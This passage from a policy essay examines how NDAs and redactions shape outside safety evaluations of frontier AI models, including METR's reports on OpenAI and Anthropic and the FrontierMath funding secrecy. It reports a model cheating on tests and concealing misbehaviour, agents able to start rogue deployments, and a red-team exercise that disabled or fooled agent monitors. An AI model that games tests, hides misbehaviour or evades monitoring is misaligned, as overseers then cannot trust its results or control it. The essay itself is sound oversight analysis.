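- **When rivals found out.** Press reports give only the latest possible date for this. Engineers who have changed employer could say in an anonymous survey how early they used to hear about competitors' models, and how often they believed what they heard.
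- **What a day of notice costs.** A sales team could compare the contracts it lost in the month before launches that leaked with those it lost before launches that didn't. The samples would be small, and launches that leak may also be the ones that customers care most about.

The outsiders' leak rate is the hardest to measure, and the dedicated evaluators' clean record doesn't establish it. If 50 people with the leak rate implied by the tenfold assumption had carried out 30 eight-day tests, they would still have had a 72% chance of finishing without a leak.

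In a longer trial, with 50 outsiders given access to each of 24 models for 90 days, the developer would see at least one leak 95% of the time at the tenfold rate, assuming it notices every leak. Ruling out the lower rate, at which outsiders are only as likely to leak as staff, would take about 240 models, far more than developers release. But developers hardly need to rule it out, since at that rate outsiders add only a few hours of notice per model.

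## What confidentiality costs safety research, and how reporting can be arranged

Confidentiality terms that stop a tester from giving information to a developer's rivals also limit what the tester can tell everyone else. A developer with the right to remove launch dates from a report can usually remove other things too, and readers can't judge evidence they don't see. How much this harms safety research depends on what the developer removes, whether the tester may tell readers that something is missing, and whether the missing part is ever published.

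### Reports that needed OpenAI's approval

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. It had worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had taken out:

- further detail about an "assurance checklist", a set of points about the model on which METR wanted OpenAI's assurance, and some of its exact wording;
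- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

The reasoning extracts were probably the largest loss to other researchers, who could have used them to see how the model approached its tasks. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since o1-preview in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason, because other developers can train their own models on such text. So at least some of the material METR removed, which included no launch plans, related to OpenAI's methods.

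METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had the same conditions. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

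OpenAI let METR publish some unflattering findings. METR detected cheating on its tests by this model more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Because of the cheating, METR couldn't say how long a task the model could usually finish. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A communications team protecting the company's image would have had good reason to cut these findings, so their publication supports METR's account of the review. But it isn't evidence of what a developer would do with a finding serious enough to delay a launch.

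### The secret sponsor of FrontierMath

Confidentiality terms can also hide who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

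In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on LessWrong that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access to the problems until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems and solutions. It could see a large share of them, but not a set that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI was funding their work. Besiroglu said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

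OpenAI had a plausible commercial reason for the secrecy, since a company that pays for hard mathematics problems probably has a model that is getting good at mathematics. The secret lasted only about six weeks, but it kept contributors from making an informed choice and readers of the o3 announcement from knowing that OpenAI had seen many of the questions. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch pointed to innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result, such as more computing power in OpenAI's test and a different selection of problems, but readers who had found out late about OpenAI's access had reason to be more skeptical.

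The contract could have protected OpenAI's plans with less harm if it had let Epoch name its sponsor from the start and keep quiet only about the model. Scientific journals likewise expect authors to disclose company funding.

Testers of unreleased models face a similar problem when they describe their access. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the contract's terms are confidential, and METR's confidentiality levels cover its relationships with developers (METR, 2026). A small research group may not know whether it can say that a developer refused its request for a version without safety filters. Readers need that fact to interpret a test that found nothing dangerous. If the group stays silent to be safe, the only account of its access is the one in the developer's system card.

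### Four competitors and one evaluator

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* is the best test so far of whether rivals will share secrets with one outside body. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment" inside these companies, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The exercise had four steps:

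1. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish. It could remove a fact or have METR present it anonymously.
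4. METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the systems monitoring the agents varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. These findings are awkward for all four companies, but METR could publish them because no company had the right to approve the text. Some earlier agreements had included that right.

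The exercise led to no known leak from one company to another. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR deeper access later in the year, which they probably would not have done if they thought METR had passed their secrets to each other.

METR was open about the drawbacks of the terms. Companies could leave without anyone announcing it until they approved their non-public information for publication. This "silent exit" probably made it easier to get four competitors to join an untried exercise. But a company with bad results has the most reason to leave, and a reader of the public report can't tell whether four companies started or six. METR could fix this by publishing how many companies started, which would reveal nothing about anyone's models.

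METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it made that judgment alone. It acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text didn't mark these removals. It also set a high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. The companies didn't have to request these omissions, so no rule about redactions would reveal them.

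METR protected commercial information by not comparing the companies. If it had said that one company's internal model was far ahead, the other three would have learned something valuable. But avoiding comparisons also hid which company had the weakest monitoring. Customers and regulators would like to know that, and it would hardly help a rival build a better model.

### Anthropic's redactions in the second exercise

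The second exercise ran from August to October 2026 and covered only Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with staff. They also read the private version of its August Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers of its models.

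In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase came from AI. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

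The surviving text contains a surprising amount of pre-release information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists some of it:

- Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training had finished in July, August to September, and September to October.
- Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
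- Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Anthropic therefore let METR publish that the models existed, roughly when they were ready, that they were improving quickly and how useful they were inside the company. A rival could read all this within weeks of Model 4's training. A developer might cite the need to keep most of these facts secret as a reason to refuse outside researchers. Anthropic protected the explanation for the speed-up, which is closer to a method than to a launch plan.

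The redactions still kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR's team had some internal disagreements. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck ahead. Readers have to take that judgement on trust, even though whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether it is correct.

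Even with heavy redaction, the assessment also gave the public a useful correction that it couldn't have got from Anthropic alone. Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below two and the true figure was plausibly higher. It adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

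### How the terms changed

METR's terms improved in some ways over these projects and worsened in others. The table compares them.

| | GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Control over the text | OpenAI approved the whole report | each company approved non-public facts about itself | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
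| Notice of redactions | METR described the review process | only where METR thought them highly relevant | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted, and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
| Time from the end of the work to publication | published around release | about nine weeks | about two weeks |

The right to announce redactions is the most important gain. METR used it to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the November report know they are seeing a minority of the best evidence and can adjust their confidence, while readers of the May report had to rely on METR's decision about what to mention. However, METR couldn't describe some redactions clearly without giving away what they covered.

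A company can avoid redacting anything by leaving evidence out of its own report, which may leave an evaluator with little to disclose. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in its February 2026 Risk Report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR noted this in its review and said that it hadn't reviewed whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

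A lighter review in October had stricter formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made only wording changes, clarifications and some changes to their methodology. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had much less information that the company might have wanted to protect. The sensitivity of the evidence may predict the result better than the company's formal power to block a report.

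On 14 October METR set out what it now asks of developers: private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions and the limits on its access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three studies for each developer: whether training might hide signs of worse misbehaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The third is the hardest to publish, as the Anthropic case showed. The first two mostly concern failures and safeguards, so publishing them could help an attacker but would be of little use to a competitor.

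### Whether the redactions were justified

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions the day the report came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

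This argument is stronger than the usual case for commercial secrecy. If fast progress is dangerous, an explanation of how to achieve it is dangerous too, whoever benefits from hiding it. But Anthropic does benefit, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a redaction when either could justify it. The argument also applies better to details of which research tasks a company has automated, and how, because these would help a competitor copy it. The size of the speed-up, or an evaluator's reasons for distrusting a particular estimate, would help much less, although a large speed-up could persuade a rival to spend more on automating its own research.

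Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators can't yet stand in for public evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself, six weeks before the Anthropic report. An auditor can vouch for a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules and others know what the auditor's signature means. The study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, so a verdict based on private evidence is only the opinion of some well-informed people. METR's report partly supports her argument, because the researchers who had seen everything still disagreed and readers who hadn't couldn't tell who was right.

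The following week, OpenAI published its own study of how much AI was speeding up its research, with richer data than METR had been allowed to show, and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reported. The study shows that a developer can publish detailed evidence on the subject, but OpenAI may have had less to hide. If companies publish freely when AI isn't speeding them up much and redact when it is, the public evidence will make the industry's progress look slower than it is. Two reports can't establish such a pattern.

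### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Reuters reported in October that, in negotiations over the details, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

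The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October give METR much more freedom than it had in the summer. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, without revealing what was redacted. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of the models.

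Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it sometimes shares them after internal approval. The six METR evaluators' colleagues can't see their work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. Both measures address the risk that an evaluator will carry information between competitors, and neither reduces what the six may tell the public about risk.

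Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can contest. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. It is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

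The November report wasn't done under this arrangement, as McCandlish pointed out, because METR started the work when Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. The first assessment under the new terms will show whether the "narrow" categories make much difference. Much of the evidence about what speeds up AI research could count as compute or training information, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

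OpenAI signed its own agreements with outside evaluators in November. Both companies had already hosted shorter stays. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents, and two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. The researcher at Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, so current models would find it much harder. Both teams could publish such findings without revealing anything about a coming launch.

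In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents that illustrate why it helps to keep evidence on the developer's equipment. Attackers stole a key to public models earlier in the year and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Anthropic compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks. US law keeps examiners' reports on individual banks secret, so the public sees even less of them than of METR's work. The comparison is limited, though, because an examiner's agency can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. METR can do neither, and its influence comes mainly from publishing. Redaction therefore does more harm when the evaluator is a nonprofit than when it is a regulator.

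METR's access still depends on the companies' consent. Mother Jones reports that during the summer project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since tightened its rules, and a researcher in that position would now have to withdraw from the work. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies.

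### What laws and company policies let developers redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report with each new frontier model. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

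"Trade secret" is a narrower term than "commercially sensitive". In California a trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A launch date could qualify for a few weeks. Embarrassing test results would be harder to defend as trade secrets, although a developer could argue that competitors would learn from them which approaches fail. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, so enforcement depends on the chance that the state's Attorney General will later ask to see the original.

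Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the state may know of a danger from an unreleased model that the public doesn't know about, though it sees only the developer's summary.

The European Union's code of practice gives the regulator more information. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office an unredacted report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. The developer has to publish a summarised version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Act requires officials who read the full report to keep it confidential.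 The system may not cover models that a company only uses internally, since lawyers disagree on whether the Act applies to them. Meta has also refused to sign the code.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, covers internal models more directly. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has committed Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers models it hasn't released and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review a version with few or no redactions. Anthropic can amend the policy at any time.

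### Delays, schedules and reports to government

The arrangements differ in what they hide, from whom and for how long:

| Arrangement | What stays hidden | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves each report | any non-public fact it objects to | everyone but the developer and the evaluator | until the developer publishes it |
| Publication after a fixed delay | the whole report | everyone but the developer and the evaluator | the length of the delay |
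| Regular report on several companies together | which company a finding concerns | the public, and partly rivals | indefinitely |
| Full report to government, redacted public version | trade secrets and security details | the public and rivals | indefinitely |
| Evaluators inside the company | agreed categories of information | the public and rivals, and for some categories the evaluators too | indefinitely |

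Delayed reporting works best for information about timing. If a company waited three to six months to report a routine upgrade, rivals would learn little, since they would probably have matched the model by then. But the delay can also make the report useless to the people it is meant to warn. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the company now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A legislator who read in May about its November models would probably be reading about systems it had already replaced.

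It therefore makes sense to publish the conclusions at once and the evidence later. METR came close to this in November, but Anthropic set no date for releasing the rest. An agreement could require the developer to publish the redacted passages after, say, nine months, except those it gave a new reason to withhold. Evidence about methods might stay secret for longer, but a survey of staff productivity on a model that had since gone on sale would contain little that still needed protecting. SB 53's five-year rule requires developers to keep the originals of the documents it covers, but not to publish them.

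Unlike a test of a near-final model, a scheduled assessment of the whole company every few months gives no hint that a launch is close. It also covers models that the company never intends to release. METR considers such periodic assessments much more promising for judging the risk of misbehaving AI than a report on a single model at its public launch.

Combining several companies' results in one report gives them only limited protection from each other. Suppose an evaluator publishes only the average of four companies' scores on a test, and it is 75. A company that knows it scored 60 can work out that the other three averaged 80. If the report covered only two companies, each could calculate the other's score exactly. The public, which could do the least commercial harm with the scores, learns only the average. Combining results works better for statements such as "at least one company's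 monitoring failed this test", because a company that passed can't tell which of its rivals failed.

A full report to government avoids that problem, since no competitor reads it. It also lets someone with legal powers act on evidence too sensitive to publish. But other researchers can't check the government's interpretation of that evidence. As long as the methods are as unsettled as Cotra says, a government office could misread a private report as easily as anyone else. The office could reduce that risk by letting a few outside scientists, bound by the same secrecy and the same limits on trading, read the full version and publish whether they agree with its conclusions.
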